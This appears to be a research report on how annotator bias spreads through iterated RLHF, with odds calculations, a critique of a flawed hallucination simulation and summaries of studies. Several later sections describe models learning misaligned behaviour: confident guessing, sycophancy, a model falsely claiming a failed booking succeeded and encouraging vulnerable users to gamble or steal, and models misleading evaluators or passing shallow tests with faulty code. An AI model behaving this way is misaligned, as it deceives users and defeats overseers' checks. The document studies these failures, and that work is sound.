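### A comparison run with random errors

The researcher also needs a run in which the annotator is as inaccurate as the biased one but its extra errors are random. If the unbiased annotator picks the better answer with frequency a₀ and the biased one with frequency a, the required flip rate is

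e = (a₀ − a) / (2a₀ − 1)

With accuracies of 75 and 65 per cent, the program should flip 20 per cent of the unbiased annotator's labels.

The researcher has to recalculate the flip rate every round. If the policy learns to write more confident falsehoods, the biased annotator will see more of the pairs that mislead it. Suppose its accuracy falls to 60 per cent by round 3, while the unbiased annotator in the random-error run stays at 75 per cent before flipping. The flip rate then needs to rise to 30 per cent. If the researcher left it at 20, the annotator with random errors would be more accurate than the biased one, and the researcher might mistake the effect of that gap in accuracy for an effect of bias.

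Matching on accuracy is still imperfect, because errors on some pairs matter more than errors on others. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping the 30 per cent of labels where the two answers were closest in score nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while flipping the 30 per cent where the gap was widest left most of it intact. In the smaller reward model, the first change reversed 40 per cent of preferences and the second reversed 23 per cent.

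A bias for confidence also tends to change the outcome on close pairs. To allow for this, the researcher can sort the pairs into bands by the difference in true quality and match the two annotators' error rates within each band. Only the biased annotator's mistakes will then favour confident answers.

The run with random errors may look much like the unbiased one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models were robust to a fair amount of random label flipping on every dataset it tested. If the biased run does much worse than a run with equally many random errors, the researcher has good reason to attribute the difference to the direction of the errors.

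### A single round with the same number of labels

An effect of bias after four rounds of 1,000 labels could come from the repetition or from the number of labels, since four rounds give the biased annotator four times as many chances to influence the reward model as one round does. To separate the two, the researcher collects 4,000 labels at once on π_sft's answers and trains for one round.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar comparison without an annotator bias. They held the total number of preference pairs constant and divided it among different numbers of rounds. Using more rounds, with fewer pairs in each, raised benchmark scores and made training more stable, until further division brought little benefit. But iterated training also worsened the growth in response length. Since iterated training can improve a policy by one measure while strengthening an unwanted behaviour, a bias study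 should report both.

The policy should write the answers in both runs. When Shen and colleagues trained for a single round on the policy's own answers instead of existing answers from other models, the average answer length after training rose from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The same reward model ranked both sets of answers. Liu and colleagues took their first round's answers from an existing dataset and later ones from the policy, so the change between their first two rounds combines the effects of repeating the training and changing the source of the answers.

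The single-round and iterated runs must also have the same amount of policy training. If the policy restarts from π_sft every round, the final policy has been trained for only one round, which was 6,000 steps in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, so the single-round policy should also get 6,000. If the policy continues from round to round, it has been trained for 24,000 steps by the end, and the single-round policy needs the same number. Extra passes over the same labels may achieve little, though, since Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain from training on their first dataset for more than one pass.

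Studies also need enough rounds to show whether a trend reverses. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds with pooled labels and restarts. An unwanted behaviour spread quickly in the first three rounds but was largely suppressed by the fifth, although answer quality fell somewhat.

All these comparisons are feasible at a small scale. A four-round run took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and scoring the test answers with the gold model took another 18 hours. Biased, unbiased and random-error runs with eight seeds each would take about 1,270 hours on one processor, or just under a week on eight. The single-round runs would add less time.

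### What to record each round

If a simulation saves only the final policy's score, the researcher cannot tell where a bias entered or when it grew. The researcher should record the following in every round of every run.

| Part of the loop | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs | How often each answer has the biased feature, and how often only one does | Whether the labels can still teach a preference for the feature |
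| Labels | How often the annotator picks the better answer, and how often the one with the feature | Whether the simulated bias has changed strength |
| Reward model | Accuracy on the annotator's labels and on the true ones; the score difference between matched answers with and without the feature | How much of the bias the reward model has learned |
| Policy | Rates of false answers, refusals and the feature; average length | What reached the policy, and any side effects |
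| Distance | KL divergence from π_sft and from the start of the round | Whether one policy has simply moved further |
| Scores | The reward model's score and the unbiased standard's score on the same test answers | Overoptimisation |

An annotator's preference for confident answers may seem to weaken over several training rounds even though the annotator has not changed. If the policy has become so confident that both answers in nearly every pair sound certain, the preference will hardly affect the new labels.

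Reward-model accuracy also needs to be used alongside other measures. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping one label in ten at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive to the flipped labels.

The reward model's own score is an even poorer guide. *Aligning to Illusions* used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half its labels flipped picked answers no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. The score that the flipped-label model gave its chosen answer still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of four, whatever the scores measure.

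Tasks with known answers can reveal damage that preference scores miss. Liu and colleagues repeated their three rounds with a penalty for length, which kept answers near 2,000 characters. The policy's win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, rose from 29.4 per cent after round 1 to 50.5 per cent after round 3. Its score on a test of truthfulness rose from the original model's 52.5 to 57.6, but its score on school mathematics fell from 72.0 to 65.8.

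The researcher should take these measurements several times within a round, because a policy can improve and then deteriorate before the round ends. Measuring every 300 steps, as Wolf and colleagues did, gives 20 measurements and 40,000 test answers a round. Saving the answers themselves takes little storage and lets other researchers rescore them with a better judge or with human raters.

### A ten-round simulation with no training step

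In *Automating RLHF-Based Hallucination Tracking*, Al-Yaychli, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) set out to track hallucination over ten rounds of RLHF with biased feedback. They report that the measured hallucination rate fell from 50 per cent to below 1 per cent in all four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, Phi-1 and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B), while an "intrinsic" rate stayed high in three. They conclude that biased feedback can hide a growing tendency to hallucinate behind accurate answers.

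The description of the program does not support this conclusion. The program starts with 1,000 texts, half of them labelled as hallucinations. In each round the model writes a continuation of up to five tokens (words or parts of words) for every text. A simulated annotator then relabels each hallucination as correct with a probability of 40 per cent, and never changes the label of a correct text. The "measured" hallucination rate is the share of texts that still have the hallucination label.

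Al-Yaychli and colleagues include a policy update in their general account of RLHF, but not in their list of what the program does each round. They describe no reward model that learns from the labels and no change to any model's parameters. Nor does the relabelling rule take account of what the model wrote. The expected rate after t rounds is therefore the same for every model:

measured rate = 50% × 0.6^t

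This gives 30 per cent after one round, and the reported figures are 30.2, 29.6 and 28.4 per cent for the three models with published first-round rates. Chance alone would typically move the figure by about one point. After ten rounds the formula gives 0.3 per cent, or three texts in 1,000, and the reported rates correspond to one, one, three and four texts. The fit is looser for DeepSeek-Coder, which had reached about 0.1 per cent by round 9, when the formula predicts 0.5, but that is a difference of only four texts.

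The annotator's mistakes alone would therefore produce the fall in the measured rate that Al-Yaychli and colleagues attribute to corrections from human feedback. By round 10, the annotator has wrongly approved about 497 of the 500 hallucinations. A worse annotator would make the result look better. With a miss rate of 80 per cent, the measured rate would fall to 10 per cent after one round, whereas with a perfect annotator it would stay at 50 per cent.

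The decline also depends on drawing a new error every round. If the annotator instead had a lasting misconception about particular texts, it would approve the same 40 per cent each round, and the rate would fall to 30 per cent in round 1 and stay there.

The intrinsic rate is not a measurement of the models either. It comes from an assumed growth curve:

intrinsic rate = min(100%, 50% × 1.25^t)

The curve gives 62.5, 78.1 and 97.7 per cent in the first three rounds and reaches its ceiling of 100 per cent in round 4. Al-Yaychli and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Coder reached the ceiling in round 2. They also mention an "adaptive correction" that gradually reduces the growth, but give no formula. Slower growth would make it harder to explain how the model reached the ceiling so early.

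The other models depart further from the curve. Sheared-LLaMA's intrinsic rate starts at about 23 per cent and ends at 45.2, but a curve that starts at 50 and grows can never be below 50. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate falls, then rises sharply from round 5 and also ends at 45.2. The curve could do the opposite, rising and then falling, if its growth rate shrank until it became negative. For Phi-1 the researchers used a "decay model", and its intrinsic rate fell to about zero. They present this as evidence of "true correction", but they had assumed the fall in the simulation.

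| Quantity | From the stated rules | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, round 1 | 30% | 28.4% to 30.2% for three models |
| Measured rate, round 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Intrinsic rate, round 2 | 78.1% | 100% for DeepSeek-Coder |
| Intrinsic rate, round 10 | 100% | 100% for DeepSeek-Coder, about 0% for Phi-1, 45.2% for the other two |
| Average of the two rates, round 10 | 50.2% | About 50% for DeepSeek-Coder |

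Al-Yaychli and colleagues use the average in the last row as their overall measure of risk, and they count a model as having failed if its average exceeds 80 per cent. Under their rules, the average should not be expected to get that high, because the measured rate is about 30 per cent after round 1 and falls from there. Even with an intrinsic rate of 100 per cent, the average would be at most about 65 per cent, and this maximum falls towards 50 per cent as the measured rate approaches zero. They nonetheless project that DeepSeek-Coder's average will reach 100 per cent at round 12.77.

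They defend the 40 per cent miss rate by citing studies that deliberately corrupt 30 to 40 per cent of labels. Those studies use symmetric noise, in which errors go in both directions, whereas this annotator errs only by approving hallucinations. The rate is still defensible, because it is lower than the miss rates estimated from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers for ordinary and assertive answers.

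Running the program with training switched off would have exposed the problem. If the hallucination curve does not change, it is not measuring the effect of training. A valid experiment would train a policy on the labels, ask it new questions with known answers, and count its false answers without consulting the biased annotator.

The 40 per cent miss rate also gives no reason, on its own, to expect hallucination to grow by a quarter every round, as assumed. An annotator who compares a true answer with a false one, and picks at random when they miss the falsehood, still chooses the true answer 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned from those labels would rank the true answer higher.

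## Calculating how a bias passes from labels into the model

Annotators who miss 40 per cent of falsehoods still mostly prefer true answers to false ones, but they can teach a model to make things up when the alternative to a false answer is "I don't know". A researcher can estimate the size of this effect before running any experiments. They first convert the share of labels that favour one kind of answer over the other into a gap between the two answers' scores, then use that gap to calculate the change in how often the model gives each kind.

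### From label shares to the policy's odds

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt in two ways, A and B. If A wins a share s of the comparisons between them, a reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula exactly will score A higher by

gap = log( s / (1 − s) )

The gap is negative if A wins less than half the time.

Reinforcement learning then shifts probability towards the higher-scoring response until the KL penalty cancels the advantage. Let w be the weight of that penalty, which the standard formula calls β. Under the best policy, A and B earn the same reward after the deduction, because otherwise moving some probability from one to the other would raise the total:

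r(A) − w · log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) = r(B) − w · log( π(B) / π_ref(B) )

Rearranging this gives the odds of A against B after training:

π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp( gap / w )

If w is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives A exactly as often as the annotators chose it. With the same reference model, the policy's preference is stronger than the annotators' if w is below 1 and weaker if w is above 1. In the Eiffel Tower example, annotators with a bonus of 1.5 for confidence chose the hedged but true answer 38 per cent of the time. If w were 0.5 and the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained policy would give the hedged answer only 27 per cent of the time.

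*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on the same solution, but notes that algorithms such as PPO only approximate it, and only when training runs close to convergence. The effect of w also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving w, so a researcher who rescales the reward model's output before training has to rescale w too.

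### A model that guesses or admits ignorance

Consider questions on which the model either guesses or says that it doesn't know. A guess is right with probability p. The annotator prefers a right guess to an admission of ignorance, and prefers the admission to a guess they recognise as false. They mistake a share m of false guesses for right ones. A guess therefore wins with probability

s = p + (1 − p) · m

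Training rewards guessing when s is above one half, which happens when p is above (0.5 − m) / (1 − m). This threshold is 50 per cent if annotators catch every false guess, and 17 per cent if they miss 40 per cent of false guesses. If they miss half, the threshold is zero, and training favours guessing even on questions the model almost never gets right. A 40 per cent miss rate is a mild assumption, because the estimates from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were all higher.

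If p is 0.3 and m is 0.4, a guess wins 58 per cent of comparisons and the gap is 0.32. With w at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.65), or 1.91. A model that guessed half the time before training guesses 66 per cent of the time afterwards. If m were zero, a guess would win only 30 per cent of comparisons, the gap would be −0.85, and guessing would fall to about 16 per cent.

The annotators' missed errors therefore make a difference of 50 percentage points. A researcher who compared the trained model only with its starting point would see a rise of 16 points and overlook the fall that accurate labels would have produced.

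These annotators mislabel 28 per cent of the comparisons. If accurate annotators had 28 per cent of their labels flipped at random, a guess would win 41 per cent of the time. The rate of guessing would then fall to 33 per cent instead of rising to 66 per cent.

### Four rounds with the same annotators

The effect of later rounds depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. If every round uses the original model, the calculation is the same each time, and guessing stays at 66 per cent. If each round uses the previous round's policy, each round multiplies the odds of guessing by another 1.91. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(t · gap / w), so four rounds at a weight of 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.125.

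| Share of responses that are guesses | m = 0.4, original model as reference | m = 0.4, previous policy as reference | m = 0, original model as reference | m = 0, previous policy as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 66% | 66% | 16% | 16% |
| Round 2 | 66% | 78% | 16% | 3% |
| Round 3 | 66% | 87% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Round 4 | 66% | 93% | 16% | 0.1% |

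Because 70 per cent of the guesses are false, the share of all responses that are false rises from 35 per cent to 46 per cent in round 1, and to 65 per cent by round 4 if the reference moves. A moving reference helps when annotators are accurate, because the effect of their accurate labels compounds in the same way.

Some developers use moving references. Liu and colleagues used the latest checkpoint as the frozen reference in each round of DPO, and Shen and colleagues also updated the reference every round. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a similar accumulation of length bias, which it attributes to annotators' preference for longer answers. It warns that iterative self-alignment, in which a model helps to label its own answers, compounds the bias.

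A moving reference can also make a rare behaviour common before anyone notices. If the model starts by guessing on only 1 per cent of these questions, the same annotators raise that to 1.9 per cent in the first round, an increase a small test could easily miss. By round 4 the rate is 12 per cent.

### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the reward model cannot distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. It gives all guesses the same score, based on their overall win rate of 58 per cent. If it could distinguish them, it would score false guesses 0.41 below "I don't know", because they win only 40 per cent of those comparisons, and training would then reduce false guesses. A real reward model will distinguish some right guesses from wrong ones, so the actual result should lie between these two cases. But when annotators miss more than half of false guesses, this ability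 stops helping, because the labels themselves rank false guesses above "I don't know".

The example also generously assumes that annotators reject every falsehood they notice. In Hosking and colleagues' regression, refusing to answer lowered a response's score more than a factual error did. If annotators chose half of the false guesses they recognised, a guess would win 79 per cent of comparisons, and the rate of guessing would reach 93 per cent in the first round.

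The calculation holds p and m fixed, although either could change as the policy does. The policy may learn to guess only where it has a good chance of being right, which raises p, or to word its guesses more assertively, which raises m. If p stayed the same and m rose from 0.4 to 0.82, the estimate for assertive answers, guessing would reach 98 per cent even with the original model as the reference.

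Finally, the formula assumes unlimited labels and training that finds the best policy. These assumptions matter most when the penalty is weak. With the weight of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the formula predicts a policy that always guesses, but a few thousand training steps may not produce one. For weak penalties, it is safer to use the formula to predict only the direction and limit of the change.

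### Which errors fresh labels correct

Suppose the first reward model is trained on too few labels and learns a gap of 1.0 in favour of guessing, instead of the 0.32 that its annotators' choices imply. The policy then guesses 88 per cent of the time. In the next round, the same annotators label a large batch of the new policy's responses, and these labels correct the reward model's gap to 0.32. If policy training restarts from the original model, guessing falls back to 66 per cent.

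The two batches of labels cannot bring guessing down to 16 per cent. That would take a gap of −0.85, which annotators would have produced if they had caught every falsehood, and neither batch contains the information needed to recover that gap.

The repair also depends on restarting. If the second round uses the first round's policy as its reference, the corrected gap still favours guessing, and the share rises from 88 to 93 per cent. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting was the most robust way to begin a round.

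To reduce annotator error, developers have to change the labelling, such as by giving annotators more time or a reference answer to check against. In this example, training stops rewarding guesses once the miss rate falls below 29 per cent.

### When answers of the same kind get different scores

Real reward models don't give every guess the same score. Shapira and colleagues' analysis allows for this. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. The multiplier on the odds of that behaviour becomes

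average of exp(r / w) over answers that show it ÷ average of exp(r / w) over answers that don't

with both averages taken over the reference model's own answers. If all the answers of a kind have the same score, this reduces to exp(gap / w).

They also express the result as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Let g be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

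change in the rate of the behaviour = Cov( g, exp(r / w) ) ÷ average of exp(r / w)

So training increases the behaviour exactly when it is over-represented among answers with a high exponential score. When the penalty is strong, the behaviour's rate changes by approximately Cov(g, r) / w. This equals q(1 − q) times the difference in average score, divided by w, where q is the starting rate. For the guessing example, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.32 / 0.5, or 16 percentage points, which is very close to the exact figure. The factor q(1 − q) also explains why one round has little effect on a model that almost always corrects the user.

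Shapira and colleagues connect the scores with the labels through a bias statistic defined on "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The statistic is the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the annotators' preferences exactly, this average equals the difference in average score between the agreeing and correcting answers.

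Averaging log-odds can give a different answer from averaging win rates. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers are mild and win 60 per cent of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10 per cent are outrageous and win 1 per cent. Annotators choose the agreeing answer 54 per cent of the time overall, but the bias statistic, which averages log-odds, is −0.09 because the outrageous answers have strongly negative log-odds.

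Training on these labels can still increase agreement. The sign of the average predicts the direction of change only when the penalty is strong enough, in this example at a weight above about 10. At a weight of 0.5, the odds of agreement double, because training nearly eliminates the outrageous answers, which had lowered the average, and makes the mild ones more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible with an example in the other direction, where a few corrections with very high scores outweigh the others as the penalty weakens. A researcher who has the reward model's scores should therefore calculate the ratio of exponential averages at the weight used in training.

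The result also becomes less certain when the reward model can't represent the preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the difference in average score is at least

bias statistic − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the average error is 2 percentage points, the statistic must exceed 0.22 to guarantee that the reward model favours agreement. The largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression were only about 0.24. In one constructed case with four answers, the statistic is +0.32 but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07.

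Best-of-N sampling differs because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If every guess scores even slightly above every admission of ignorance, the best of four answers will be a guess unless all four are admissions. A policy that guesses half the time before selection will therefore guess 94 per cent of the time after it, whether the gap in scores is 0.32 or 0.01. Variation in scores among guesses and among admissions weakens the effect.

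### A test with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this path by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

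They then used best-of-N sampling on a standard fine-tuned model. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the scores had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where the scores had favoured correction. The method partly guarantees this result, since it used reward-model scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. However, they had sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, so the preference carried over from one model to another, which is more informative.

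The experiment started with reward models that were already trained, so it tests how scores change behaviour, but not how labels produced those scores. An agreement bias in a public reward model could come from its annotators or from errors in how the model learned from their labels.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators may favour answers that match their own beliefs, so the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Bai and colleagues collected their data this way. A simulation could test the conjecture by giving the annotator the user's false belief in one run and withholding it in another.

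### Subtracting a penalty for the unwanted behaviour

If a biased reward model favours agreement, developers can subtract an amount λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement. This λ is w times the logarithm of the ratio of exponential averages, or zero if that ratio is below 1. They prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the original model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

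In the guessing example, the required penalty is 0.32, the size of the gap, and it returns the rate of guessing to 50 per cent. Accurate labels would have reduced the rate to 16 per cent. The penalty prevents training from making the model worse, but does not produce the improvement that better annotators would have brought.

The correction also requires a program that detects when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. The model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a false claim through selective framing instead of saying "you're right". Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average value. They did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy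 under best-of-N sampling.

Work on length suggests that the size of such a penalty must be chosen carefully. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), adding a length penalty to iterative DPO shortened the average answer by only about 1 per cent, from 1,709 to 1,689. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports a much larger effect on its training pairs, where the chosen coefficient reduced the average difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers from 1,031 characters to −21. A penalty smaller than the gap only slows the drift, and if the reference model is updated every round, the uncorrected part accumulates.

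### Repeated training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran several rounds of training with deliberately exploitable feedback. They simulated users who rate a conversation, as ChatGPT's users do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than annotators who compare pairs. In each round, the latest version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct held conversations with users played by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

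In one scenario, which resembled hallucination, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to rate the model badly when it reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, people tempted by gambling, drugs or theft gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. The original safety-trained model almost never behaved this way in either scenario, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

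Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the second scenario exploitable. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to encourage them while treating the rest appropriately.

The odds formula shows how so few users can have such an effect. Suppose exploitable users prefer encouragement to honest advice 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else prefers it 10 per cent of the time. If the model can't tell them apart, encouragement wins 11.6 per cent of the pooled comparisons, which gives a gap of −2.0, and training suppresses encouragement. If the prompt reveals which kind of user is writing, the gap is −2.2 for the other users but +2.2 for the exploitable ones, so training favours encouragement for exploitable users however few they are.

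In the main experiment, a description of the user hinted at whether they were gullible. When only the user's favourite colour distinguished gullible users from the others instead, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. When half the users were exploitable and nothing in the opening message distinguished them, the model had to identify them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

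Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. Williams and colleagues name Bai and colleagues' method as an exception, since annotators who converse with the model reveal something about themselves. A model can still learn to target certain kinds of questions. If annotators miss errors mainly in pharmacology, training can encourage guessing on pharmacology questions and discourage it on others.

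Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned the next-highest-scoring behaviour, which was to talk users out of booking.

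Williams and colleagues wrote the feedback rules to be exploitable and made the booking tool fail every time, so their results do not measure how often such behaviour would arise with real users. They argue that exploitable feedback from a small minority of people is enough to produce it.

In Hahm and colleagues' five-round experiment, the unwanted behaviour declined only after it had become so common that most new comparisons were no longer mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. The odds formula does not predict this decline because it assumes an unlimited supply of mixed pairs. In the guessing example with a moving reference, mixed pairs fall from 50 per cent of comparisons at the start to 13 per cent after round 4.

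### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had a similar problem when OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable responses.

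Reward gaps add up in proportion to their weights, so a modest change in the weights can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.4 below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.8 above it in user ratings. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training on the primary signal alone reduces agreeable answers from 50 to 31 per cent. If the primary signal gets 60 per cent of the weight and user ratings get 40, the combined gap is +0.08 and agreeable answers rise from 50 to 54 per cent.

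OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company itself. The update included several changes, some of them to memory, and OpenAI published no comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. The case therefore supports the calculation only in a general way. It also concerns a single update, so it provides no evidence about whether bias accumulates over rounds.

The checks before release failed for a reason that applies to simulations too. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users liked it. None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

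## Measuring the effect on hallucination

An evaluation can avoid the mistake in Al-Yaychli and colleagues' ten-round simulation by testing the policy on the same questions, with known answers, after every round and keeping the biased annotator out of the grading. Even with a reliable grader, a single hallucination rate can be misleading.

### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sort responses to short factual questions into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions such as "I don't know". They report each as a share of all questions. It also helps to calculate

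accuracy when answering = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

They trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested it on four sets of questions. The table gives averages for the tests in which the model had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Training | Wrong | Right | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
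| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% | 25% |
| The same, with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions score the same as errors | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions score between right and wrong answers | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% | 60% |

Compared with the released model, the model in the third row gave 37 per cent fewer wrong answers but also 38 per cent fewer right ones, so it hallucinated less only because it answered fewer questions. The model in the last row abstained about as often but kept nearly all its right answers, so it had become much better at choosing which questions to answer. Accuracy alone would also be misleading, since the model in the fourth row gave the most right answers and almost twice as many wrong ones.

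Wei and colleagues also combine the rates into one score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model with 30 per cent right and 20 per cent wrong scores the same as one with 55 per cent right and 45 per cent wrong, although the second gives more than twice as many false answers. A bias study should therefore publish the separate rates.

Because iterated training often lengthens answers, a researcher should report the number of false claims per answer alongside the total number of claims. Suppose a policy's typical answer grows from five claims, one of them false, to fifteen claims, two of them false. The share of claims that are false drops from 20 to 13 per cent, while the number of false claims per answer doubles. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, which would show no change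 here, though it acknowledges that degrees of hallucination would be natural for long answers.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

A false answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so hedging was a weak warning of error. If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, tossing a coin for ties, you would be right 56 per cent of the time.

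These figures describe finished models, so they don't show which stage of training produced them. In a simulation, the researcher can compare how often the policy hedges right and wrong answers after each round, with and without the annotator bias. If annotators penalise all hedging equally, the policy may stop hedging both. The gap between the two rates would then shrink even if the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

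Ambiguous questions need separate treatment. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models' answers were wrong 52 per cent of the time when a question did not make clear what it referred to, and only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. A policy asked "When was the tower finished?" may give a correct date for a tower the grader did not have in mind.

Training can also make the model's probabilities less reliable as predictors of whether its answers are correct. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but the model after reinforcement learning was less so. This could happen without annotator bias, because training with a weak KL penalty exaggerates even accurate preferences, so the researcher should check for the same change in the unbiased run.

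Kalai and colleagues propose a test that measures confidence through behaviour. Each question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 0.9. As t rises, a policy with a usable estimate of its own uncertainty should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right, while one that has learned to guess regardless will answer about as many at every threshold.

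### How often people accept false answers

A model can become more misleading without making more errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a problem.

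Three rewards stood in for human approval during training. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF.

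| Reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although correctness barely improved and, with the Chatbot Arena reward, fell by 1.8 points. In the reading task, evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong answers after the model's training, which is worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

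The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the evaluators had not become careless. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed all the evaluators' tests.

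Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the main result. In the reading task, the problem could have come from people's judgements or from what the reward models learned from them. The programming task had no learned reward model, so the policy must have exploited the shortcut directly, and what it learned then misled real people.

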